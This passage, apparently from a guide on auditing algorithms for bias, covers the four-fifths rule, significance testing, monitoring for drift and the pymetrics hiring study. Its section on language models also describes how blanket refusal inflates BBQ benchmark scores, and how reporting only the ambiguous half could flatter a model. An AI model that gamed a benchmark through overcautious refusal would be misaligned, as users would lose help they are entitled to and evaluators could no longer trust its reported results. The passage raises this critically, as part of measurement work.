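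These errors can shift a bias figure in either direction. If the software assigned a random 10% of each of the lender's two groups to the other group, the measured approval rates would be 54.8% and 45.2%. The measured impact ratio would be 0.82, above the four-fifths threshold, although the true ratio is below it.

Real errors are rarely random. Suppose the software labels everyone in A correctly, but mistakes 100 members of B for members of A because they live in A's neighbourhoods. These 100 people are richer than the rest of B, and the lender approves 80 of them. The measured approval rates would then be 58.2% for A and 40% for B, a ratio of 0.69, so this error exaggerates the gap. An organisation that relies on estimates should ask a sample of applicants for their race and check how often the estimates match the answers, separately for approved and refused applicants.

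### Small groups and combined traits

In a group of five applicants, one decision changes the selection rate by 20 percentage points, so analysts often drop small groups or merge them into "other". Both options can hide harm to people in those groups. Combining several months of decisions for the same job is usually better, as long as the model hasn't changed.

Small numbers are a particular problem for intersectional groups, meaning those defined by two or more traits, such as Black women. But figures for single traits can miss harm to these groups. Suppose a hiring model assesses 100 men and 100 women from each of two groups, A and B. It recommends 40 of the women in B and 60 people from each of the other three sets of 100. The recommendation rates are 60% for A and 50% for B, a ratio of 0.83. Men and women also have rates of 60% and 50%. Both comparisons pass the four-fifths rule, although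 women in B are only two-thirds as likely as anyone else to be recommended.

An analyst cannot reliably check every combination of characteristics. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability make 60 groups. The lender's 2,000 applicants would average 33 in each, and some groups would be nearly empty. Searching all 60 for the worst figure will nearly always turn up something alarming by chance. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance which combinations matter most, preferably from evidence about who has faced discrimination in that setting.

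### Holding sensitive data in order to test for bias

Organisations can't test for racial bias without data on race, but the law often discourages them from collecting it. US credit rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race, with exceptions such as mortgages, where lenders must ask. This is one reason studies of other lending rely on estimates of applicants' race. The EU's data protection law places special restrictions on the use of data about ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, while its ordinary rules cover sex and age. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use the specially restricted data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

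Using demographic data such as race to select people can count as disparate treatment in the US, according to a Brookings analysis of 18 vendors of hiring assessments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar restriction in EU law. But an employer can keep race out of its model and store it in a separate file that only the model's testers can open.

Some organisations prefer not to measure gaps between groups, since the results could become evidence against them in court. But without group data, bias can go undetected. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the racial bias in the health algorithm only because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

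### How pooling hides or creates a gap

A vendor's model may assess people for hundreds of jobs. Counting all of its recommendations together can hide large gaps. In this example, a vendor assesses 200 people from each group for two jobs.

| | A: applicants | A: recommended | B: applicants | B: recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 100 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 0.67 |
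| Finance job | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 1.00 |

The pooled figures show perfect demographic parity, but the selection rates within each job fail the four-fifths rule. Favoring group B's warehouse applicants does not help a group B applicant who was rejected for a finance job.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap in one job even when no other job has a gap in the opposite direction. If a vendor fills ten jobs of equal size and recommends 58% of each group for nine of them, but 60% of group A and 30% of group B for the tenth, the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.5 for the tenth job and 0.95 for all ten pooled.

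Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose a vendor recommends 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants in both groups. If 300 of A's 400 applicants want the warehouse job and 300 of B's 400 want the finance job, the pooled rates are 50% for A and 30% for B. Statisticians call this kind of effect Simpson's paradox. Job-level figures are the right test of a screening model, but the pooled figure may still matter if the employer steered B's applicants towards the job that is harder to get, because the job-level figures wouldn't show the steering.

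### The pymetrics study

Bommasani and colleagues' study of shared hiring algorithms is the largest test of this problem using real decisions. Its data came from pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as risk tolerance and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

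Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They compared each group with the racial group that the model recommended most often for that position. They tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
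| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, uncorrected | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Shortfall in recommendations | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

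When rates are pooled across positions, the impact ratio is 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants, so both pass the four-fifths rule. When positions are tested separately, 82 of the 772 tested show adverse impact on Black applicants. Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, and almost 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Adverse impact on Asian applicants appears in 47 positions, which received 115,317 applications, and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one of them.

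The correction matters because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run 772 times, would produce about 39 false alarms even if the groups were treated alike in every position. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the results by strength of evidence and applies a stricter threshold, so that on average no more than 5% of the positions it flags are false alarms. They add that the uncorrected counts may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate particular employers.

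The shortfall is an exposure count, like the lender's 120 extra approvals. It compares a group with the most selected group and adds up the missing recommendations across the flagged positions. For Black applicants, a shortfall of 11,513 recommendations across 39,986 applications is an average gap of 29 percentage points, compared with a pooled gap of 6. The shortfall is larger for Asian applicants because pymetrics received far more applications from them.

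In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers explain the masking with a model that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Their own counts suggest that dilution played a larger part than cancellation. Only 4 of 877 positions showed adverse impact on White applicants, and the pooled gap points the same way as the flagged ones. (The same article gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but that figure is the share of their applications.)

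Grouping positions by occupation hid nearly as much adverse impact as pooling them all. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which any ratio fell below 0.8, with 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact on them.

Splitting the racial groups by gender raises the share of applications that went to positions with adverse impact on the applicant's group. The share was 25.9% for Black applicants overall, but about 44% for Black women and 35% for Black men. Much of this rise may come from the comparator, since the most selected of several race-and-gender groups tends to have a higher selection rate than the most selected racial group. Figures for gender alone would not have shown this pattern, because under 1% of women's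 applications went to positions with adverse impact on women.

### What the vendor had found, and what the data leave out

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported selection rates and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Sarah Bana, one of the study's researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that this earlier work averaged across positions and covered far fewer of them. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, an outside audit that pymetrics funded, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined how the vendor tests models against the four-fifths rule before releasing them and retrains those that fail. They inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. That result is compatible with the later one, since a model can pass the four-fifths rule on test data and fail it on actual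 applicants.

Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for Lichtenberg's (2026) article, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*. New York's guidance on bias audits appears to call for merging data from different employers, so a vendor could follow it and still miss these disparities.

The largest gap in the data is race, which is missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low, since they could not count affected people who gave no race, and 974 of the 1,746 positions had too few answers about race to test outcomes for Black applicants. They are probably right about the totals, but it is less certain that the rates are also too low, because the models may have treated applicants who gave their race differently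 from those who didn't.

The study also used American racial categories, although London was the most common city in its data. Some of the positions may therefore fall outside US employment law, whose standard the study applied.

The study can't show why the gaps arose. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games stands in for race, and adds that the employees whose results trained the models were probably not very diverse. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't tell whether an employer could justify a gap or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. They also don't know whom the employers hired, though they think a person without a recommendation was very likely to be rejected. Other vendors, especially those that screen CVs, may have quite different results.

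An employer could get some of this missing information for its own jobs. It can ask the vendor for the number of applicants and recommendations in each group for each position, instead of one ratio for the whole product. Bana also advises employers to let a random subset of applicants bypass the algorithm and see how they fare.

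## Setting thresholds for concern and alarms

A lender that "changes the threshold" could be doing any of three things. It could move the score cut-off, 600 points in the running example, which changes who gets a loan. It could change the disparity threshold, the size of gap it treats as a concern, such as an impact ratio below 0.8. Or it could change how much evidence it requires that a gap comes from how the model treats the two groups rather than from chance differences in who applied that month. The last two changes affect only whether anyone looks into the gap.

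A lender can pass a disparity threshold by changing its cut-off, without improving its model. If the lender lowered its cut-off from 600 to 592, it would approve 59.9% of A and 48.0% of B, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.786 to 0.802. It would then pass the four-fifths rule, although the gap in approval rates would still be about 12 percentage points. In other systems, a higher cut-off narrows the gap but has drawbacks. When British police leaders raised the cut-off on a face-search system to reduce its bias, forces complained of losing leads. An organisation should publish the cut-off with every bias figure and choose its disparity threshold before it sees the results.

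### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four US agencies replaced two different sets of guidelines on hiring tests with a single document, the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which includes the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). This finding matters because the Guidelines do not require employers to validate a test that has no adverse impact, meaning to show that it measures or predicts how well people do the job (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016).

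The agencies intended the rule to focus their attention on serious gaps. In their *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, they called it a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. Smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). Larger differences may not count if they are based on small numbers.

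Histories of the rule usually trace the 0.8 threshold to a California committee on employment testing in the early 1970s, which compromised between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. Nobody derived it from a theory of fairness, probability or harm. Because ratios exaggerate gaps between small percentages, an employer that selects 1% of group A and 0.7% of group B fails the rule over a difference of three people in a thousand, while one that selects everyone in A and 80% of B complies.

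Some tolerance for disparity is still necessary. Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, argues that it is hard to think of a job qualification that has no disparate impact on any group. If that is right, a threshold that allowed no disparity would flag almost every employer. This argument supports allowing some disparity, but it gives no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.8 to 0.75 or 0.9.

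US courts use the rule without treating it as binding. In 1988, four Supreme Court justices described it as no more than a rule of thumb. In *Ricci*, the promotion exam case, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed the captain's exam. The Court noted that the ratio of these pass rates was well below 80% and accepted that the city had a case to answer.

An employer can also pass the rule and still have to justify its test. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of Black police officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine in hair tests over eight years, compared with under 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of pass rates was about 0.99, but a federal appeals court held that the gap was enough for the first stage of a disparate-impact claim because it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

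An employer also can't always rely on a later stage of hiring to make up for a gap at an earlier one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the test could still challenge it. By the same reasoning, an employer whose model screens out too many people from one group can't defend the model by pointing to recruiters who later favour that group.

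### Its federal standing in 2026

The Guidelines were still in effect on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave the EEOC its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion calls the Guidelines unconstitutional on the grounds that they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and pressure employers to make decisions by race. It does not address age discrimination. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC.

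The EEOC now plans to withdraw the Guidelines. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the agency projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though such dates often slip. *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (Law360) reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review in October. If the projected dates hold, the four-fifths rule will remain EEOC guidance until January 2027.

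Its withdrawal would change less than news coverage suggests. Title VII contains no numerical threshold, and the EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that it can issue binding rules under that statute only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The other agencies that adopted the Guidelines could go on using them, and private plaintiffs and state regulators could still sue. Employers would lose an officially approved way to defend a test, though courts might continue to apply the same principles. The Supreme Court could make a larger change. Law360's *Employment Authority* reported in October that a disparate-impact case on its way there could also affect employment law.

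### Testing whether chance explains a gap

The lender knows exactly how it treated its 2,000 applicants, and it uses a significance test to draw conclusions about applicants it hasn't seen. The test estimates how often a gap at least this large would occur by chance if the model approved both groups at the same underlying rate.

The usual method is the two-proportion z-test. The analyst first pools the groups to get one approval rate, p, which is 1,000 ÷ 2,000 or 0.5 for the lender. With n for the number of applicants in each group:

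z = (A's rate − B's rate) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

The denominator of z is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance alone. In this case it is √(0.25 × 0.002), or 2.2 percentage points. The lender's gap of 12 points is 5.4 times as large, so z is 5.4. Analysts conventionally call a gap statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only 5% of the time. It would produce one as large as the lender's less than once in ten million times.

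A confidence interval shows how precisely the lender has measured the ratio. Ratios are lopsided (they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit), so the analyst works with the natural logarithm of the ratio and converts back at the end:

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √[(1 − B's rate)/B's approvals + (1 − A's rate)/A's approvals]

For the lender, this is −0.241 ± 0.089, which converts to a range of 0.72 to 0.86. The table compares the lender with a small firm that has the same rates and a large firm with a much smaller gap.

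| | Small firm | Lender | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants per group | 50 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Selection rates, B and A | 44% and 56% | 44% and 56% | 54% and 56% |
| Impact ratio | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| z | 1.2 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.53 to 1.17 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.96 to 0.97 |

The small firm fails the four-fifths rule, but its data are compatible with no gap. If its long-run approval rate were 50% for both groups, chance would still push the ratio below 0.8 for one group or the other about a quarter of the time. At a 10% approval rate, this would happen about 69% of the time. With so few approvals, Fisher's exact test is more reliable than the z-test. A small firm that finds no significant gap hasn't shown that its model is fair, since the data are equally compatible with a ratio of 0.6.

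The large firm easily passes the rule, but its gap of 2 percentage points is almost certainly real. A z-test can't show whether that gap matters, because that depends on the harm it does. Here it amounts to 2,000 fewer approvals in B.

The lender's own result certainly shows a gap, but the interval includes 0.8, so the lender can't tell whether its long-run ratio is above or below the threshold. Neither a regulator who had to prove that the ratio was below 0.8 nor a lender who had to prove that it was above 0.8 would succeed. With these selection rates, it would take about 24,000 applicants in each group to settle the question. A rule with a disparity threshold therefore also has to specify who bears the burden of proof. The four-fifths rule mostly avoids this by treating the observed ratio as exact.

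### Other disparity thresholds

The main alternative in US courts is the number of standard deviations, or z. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, the Supreme Court remarked that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that selection was random. Courts soon applied this to employment. The Labor Department also used a threshold of two standard deviations in audits of federal contractors, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that authorized the race and sex audits.

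In lending, some analysts use the standardised mean difference between the groups' scores. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and some fair-lending specialists start to worry at about 0.3. These values are conventions that appear in no US lending statute. Federal pressure to apply any such threshold has weakened. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission followed the CFPB in abandoning disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

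In 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a threshold for racial gaps in life insurance approval rates. Under the draft rule, an insurer would estimate applicants' race and compare other groups' approval rates with that of white applicants. If a gap was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, the insurer would have to test which inputs were responsible. Colorado had not adopted the draft by late 2025.

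| Threshold | Lender | Large firm | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio below 0.8 | 0.79, flagged | 0.96, passes | EEOC guidance, due for withdrawal |
| More than 2 or 3 standard deviations | 5.4, flagged | 9.0, flagged | Courts accept it as evidence |
| Standardised mean difference of about 0.3 | 0.30, on the line | 0.05, passes | Analysts' convention |
| Gap of 5 percentage points | 12, flagged | 2, passes | Colorado draft, not in force by late 2025 |
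| Ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 | 0.79, flagged | 0.96, passes | The UK welfare department's own band |

(The large firm's 0.05 is calculated for scores that follow a bell curve.) The standard-deviation rule differs from the others because it measures the strength of the evidence for a gap, while they measure its size. Used alone, it would flag nearly every large firm and hardly any small ones. A sensible policy needs one threshold of each kind, as the Colorado draft had. It also needs a way to handle a large gap that isn't yet statistically significant, such as collecting another three months of data. Otherwise, small groups will rarely trigger an alarm.

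### False alarms from many groups

Monitoring software runs so many tests that some will raise an alarm by chance. A lender that compares ten groups with the rest of its applicants every month runs 120 tests a year. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the lender will get about six false alarms a year even if the model treats everyone alike. After investigating several false alarms, staff may well ignore a real one.

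The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, each gap must be significant at the 0.5% level, which requires a z above 2.81 instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the batch below 5%, but it makes real gaps easier to miss. If the lender had only 200 applicants in each group, its 12-point gap would give a z of 2.4, which would raise an alarm in a single test but not in a batch of ten.

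The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Bommasani and colleagues used for their hundreds of hiring positions, is less strict than Bonferroni. It uses p-values, each of which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model treated the groups alike. Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.4%, 1.2%, 2.8%, 4.5% and 30%. The analyst sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1%, the second with 2%, and so on up to 5%. The last one within its limit is the third (2.8% against 3%), so the method flags the first three. Without any correction the analyst would flag four, and with Bonferroni only one. Bonferroni suits a published accusation, where one false claim does serious damage. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for internal monitoring, since a false alarm takes up a few hours of an analyst's time and a missed gap can lead to people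 being denied loans.

### Repeated looks and sequential tests

False alarms also build up when an analyst repeatedly tests a growing dataset. Suppose the lender adds each month's applicants to the earlier ones and tests the total. Each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, but the chance that at least one of the first ten raises an alarm is about 19%. If the lender kept testing indefinitely, it would eventually get a significant result from a perfectly even-handed model.

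Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. If the lender plans ten checks in advance, it can require a z above about 2.56 at each one, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Other versions let the lender check as often as it likes. For example, suppose equal numbers of people from A and B apply. If the model approves both groups at the same rate, each new approval is equally likely to come from either group. If it approves 56% of A and 44% of B, then 56% of approvals come from A. The software starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.12 (0.56 ÷ 0.5) for each approval from A and by 0.88 (0.44 ÷ 0.5) for each approval from B, and raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

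If the groups have equal rates, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the software runs. If the rates are 56% and 44%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 420 approvals on average, or about 840 applicants, so the lender would usually learn of the gap before processing half of its 2,000 applicants. This version detects only gaps that disadvantage B, and the lender would have to adjust it if more people applied from one group than the other.

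### Drift

A gap that was acceptable at launch can widen later if the lender retrains the model or a vendor changes it without telling anyone. It can also widen because the applicants change. If an advertising campaign brought in many people from group B with short credit histories, B's selection rate would fall even though the model was the same. Monitoring can detect the wider gap, but someone has to work out the cause.

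A fixed threshold detects drift poorly when the usual ratio is close to it. With 1,000 applicants per group each month and a long-run ratio of 0.786, the monthly figure would exceed 0.8 by chance about one month in three, so the dashboard would switch between red and green even if the underlying ratio stayed the same.

Factories have long used a better method, the cumulative sum, to detect when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment. Suppose the lender has investigated its 12-point gap, accepts it for now, and wants to know if it grows to 15. Each month the software subtracts 13.5 (halfway between the two) from the new gap and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if the total falls below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 6. While the gap stays at 12, the monthly additions are mostly negative, so a false alarm occurs only about once in 16 years. If the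 gap grows to 15, the alarm takes about five months on average. A single month's z-test would probably miss the change, because 3 points is only 1.4 times the usual monthly variation. The weakness of the cumulative sum is that the lender has to choose a baseline, and a method that detects only change will never raise an alarm about the original 12 points.

### Investigating an alarm

The analyst should check the data first, because faults there are common and quick to fix. The number of records should match the number of decisions, the share of people whose group is unknown should not have jumped, and the cut-off and model version should be the ones on file. If a new application form made the ethnicity question optional, for instance, the gap may have changed only among the people who still answer it. Recalculating the figures for each branch or job also helps, since one of them may have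 caused the alarm on its own.

If the gap is real, the organisation needs to know whether the model measures something relevant. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, says the test for any hiring tool is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing discrimination law to such tools, warns that they can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. An employer can check a tool's relevance by seeing whether higher scorers go on to do the job better, or by showing that the tool tests a sample of the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist.

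How much proof an employer needs is now disputed. The Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares scores with job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this far too demanding. It argues that aptitude tests, background checks and the like are presumptively job-related, and that only practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. Even on that view, an employer has to know what its model measures before it can describe the connection, which is much harder for a score built from hundreds of inputs than for a typing test.

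### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A model can be relevant to the job and still produce a larger gap between groups than necessary, which is the issue in the last stage of a US disparate-impact case. This matters more for models than for paper tests because developers can easily train hundreds of versions with different inputs and settings. Many of these versions predict about equally well overall but make mistakes about different people.

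Suppose the lender trains 100 versions, leaving out some inputs and changing the weight of others, and finds the alternative below.

| | Present model, A | Present model, B | Alternative, A | Alternative, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good approvals | 480 | 320 | 470 | 330 |
| Bad approvals | 80 | 120 | 70 | 130 |
| All approvals | 560 | 440 | 540 | 460 |
| Correct decisions | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

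The lender makes 800 good loans and 200 bad ones with either model, so it earns about the same. The alternative model raises the impact ratio from 0.79 to 0.85, but the groups' error rates, which were equal, now differ by about 4 points, and the gap in positive predictive value grows from 13 points to 15. The alternative is less discriminatory by selection rates but more discriminatory by the other measures, so the lender has to choose a criterion before it starts searching for alternatives.

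The search also raises the multiple-testing problem again. If all 100 versions had the same true ratio of 0.786, and the lender tested each on a different sample of 1,000 people per group, the best would show a ratio of about 0.88 by chance. Testing them all on the same people reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The lender should therefore check the selected version on applicants whose data was not used in the search.

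"Equally accurate" needs a definition too. Under the Guidelines, employers were supposed to prefer the less adverse of two procedures that were "substantially equally valid", which left room for a small loss of validity. The Office of Legal Counsel would require the alternative to be equally effective, taking its cost into account, and would let the employer win if equal effectiveness was reasonably debatable. It often will be, because a test on 2,000 people may not reliably distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 79%. An organisation could decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up, such as half a percentage point, and assign that loss a monetary value.

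The opinion also treats even race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance, which could cover an employer that picks a model because it narrows a racial gap. Yet under the statute an employer can be liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, and it can hardly consider one without measuring the gap. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates the decision whether to keep testing at all. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to a city that threw out results after people had sat the exam, but said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. An employer therefore probably faces less legal risk if it searches for alternatives before launch and applies the chosen model to everyone in the same way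 than if it changes results once it knows who has lost out.

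## Measuring bias in language models

The lender's model does one job, so the lender can calculate one selection rate for each group. A general language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, may summarise a CV for one customer and write a poem for the next. It has no single selection rate, because a selection rate requires a pool of applicants and a decision, and the organisation using the model supplies both. Even for one job, the rate depends on the instructions. The same model might approve 30% of applications if the lender told it to approve the strong ones, and 70% if the lender told it to refuse only the risky ones.

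Researchers usually test only whether a language model's output changes when they change a cue to someone's group and keep everything else the same. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system with so many uses, so they instead specify processes that providers and deployers should follow. A provider can test its model on invented people, but only a deployer has records of real people.

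### Questions with a missing answer

The best-known test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions. It covers nine social dimensions relevant to US English speakers, according to AVID (2026), a database of AI flaws. Each item has a short story, a question and three answers, one of which is that the question can't be answered from the story.

An item in this style might describe a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old at a bank's help desk and ask which of them couldn't use the app. The right answer is "can't tell". A second version adds that the 25-year-old had forgotten how to log in and the 70-year-old was helping, so the right answer is the 25-year-old. A third version reverses the roles, so the stereotypical answer, the 70-year-old, is correct.

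Analysts calculate accuracy and a bias score separately for the unclear and the clear questions. Among answers to the clear questions that name a person, they take the share that fit the stereotype, double it and subtract one. The score is 0 if half of those answers fit the stereotype and 1 if all do. For the unclear questions, they also multiply by the error rate, because stereotyped guesses do more harm if the model guesses often. Suppose a model answers "can't tell" to 950 of 1,000 unclear questions, and 40 of its 50 guesses fit the stereotype. Its bias score on those questions is (2 × 40/50 − 1) × 5%, or 3%.

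The unclear questions are nearly saturated. Anthropic reported accuracy above 99% on them for its largest models in 2025, in the system cards it publishes with new models. At 99.8% accuracy, the bias score can't exceed 0.2% even if every wrong answer follows the stereotype, so this half of the test can barely distinguish between leading models.

Refusing to answer also raises a model's score on the unclear questions. A model that always answered "can't tell" would get perfect accuracy and zero bias on them, but it would get every clear question wrong. A developer that reported results only for the unclear half could therefore improve its reported score by making the model less useful.

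Partial avoidance is harder to spot. Suppose a model correctly answers all 500 clear questions whose correct answer contradicts a stereotype, but only 400 of the 500 whose correct answer fits one, and declines to answer the other 100. It is 90% accurate, and its bias score is 2 × 400/900 − 1, or −11%. A caseworker who asked it which client had missed an appointment might get no answer, even though the file contained one. AVID's record of a BBQ test on OpenAI's gpt-5-nano lists accuracy as the only metric, which would not distinguish the model in this example from an equally accurate one that made stereotyped guesses.

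### Changing only the name

Paired prompts are closer to real decisions. A tester might submit the same loan file twice, once for Claire Novak and once for Keisha Jackson, and compare the answers. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes software that writes such questions automatically.

The software can state a trait outright or imply it with a first name. It rewrites the questions to focus on topics where the answers differ most, such as parental care when the trait is sex. That makes it good at finding bias, but a collection of the worst cases can't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

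Pairing makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a language model decides 1,000 of the lender's files twice, once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B. It approves only the A version of 30 files and only the B version of 10. The approval rate is therefore 2 percentage points higher with A names than with B names. The z statistic is (30 − 10)/√(30 + 10), or 3.2, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96. A 2-point gap between two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, with approval rates near 50%, would give a z statistic of only 0.9.

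Language models can also answer the same question differently on a second try, so some of those 40 changes would have happened without any change of name. The tester should submit identical copies too and count how often the answer changes.

An assistant that knows its user's name could help people differently based on that name, even if it makes no decisions about them. Analysts test for this by replaying the same request under several names, because comparing women's real chats with men's would mostly show that they ask for different things. OpenAI published a study of this kind in 2024. In one example, a user asked for simple "ECE" projects, and ChatGPT interpreted this as early childhood education when the user was named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering when the user was named William. OpenAI reported that differences reflecting a harmful stereotype were rare, at around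 one in a thousand overall. A language model did most of the judging, so that figure depends on what the model classified as a stereotype.

### Decisions about applicants and patients

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested the decisions of four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They wrote 24 job applications, 12 loan applications and 12 medical intake summaries, and tried each one with six kinds of name (white, Black and Hispanic, each male and female). For a job, the model decided whether to advance the candidate and gave a score out of 100. For a loan, it approved or refused the application and chose one of five interest-rate tiers. For a patient, it decided whether to escalate the case and rated its urgency.

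The prompts also varied: some asked for an immediate decision, some asked the model to reason first or to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, and some let it request one more piece of information. Each test covered a single decision, under instructions that resembled those given to an agent (a language model that takes actions). The models performed no multi-step tasks and never received the information they requested.

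An early draft of the study contained a mistake that other auditors could easily repeat. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores with the difference between two runs of the same file, and described the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six numbers is, on average, larger than the difference between two. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest of six dice exceeds the lowest by 4.1. For scores that follow a bell curve, the ratio is 2.25 even if names have no effect, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six scores with two.

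The final version covers 7,909 decisions and 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. In two combinations, the spread between groups was clearly wider than noise would predict, but no group consistently scored highest. In four others, all in hiring, the order of the groups was too consistent to be chance, although the differences were small. White men's names had the lowest average in all four, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100.

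Only one combination failed the four-fifths rule. When asked for an immediate decision, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. With 24 applications submitted twice, those rates represent 24 and 31 approvals out of 48, a difference of only seven decisions. Morla and colleagues used five names per group, too few to separate the effect of a group from that of particular names. They also confirmed that names signalling race signal social class.

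The study used requests for more information to test whether models treated people unequally before making a decision. Haiku asked for more information on 10 of 60 job applications with Black women's names and 5 of 60 with white women's names. That gap could easily be chance, and no model showed a reliable difference on any of the three tasks. More elaborate prompts didn't steadily widen the gaps, though the study was too small to rule out such an effect.

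Other studies differ on which groups are disadvantaged. Morla and colleagues cite two examples. In work by An and colleagues on about 361,000 CVs with randomised identities, the direction of the disparities varied. In work by Haim and colleagues, names associated with Black women received the least favourable advice across 42 prompt templates. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that an instruction to avoid bias worked in simple hiring tests but stopped working once they added realistic details about the employer. The gaps then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. These results give an employer no basis for assuming the size or direction of the bias in its own system.

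### Agents that stand in for people

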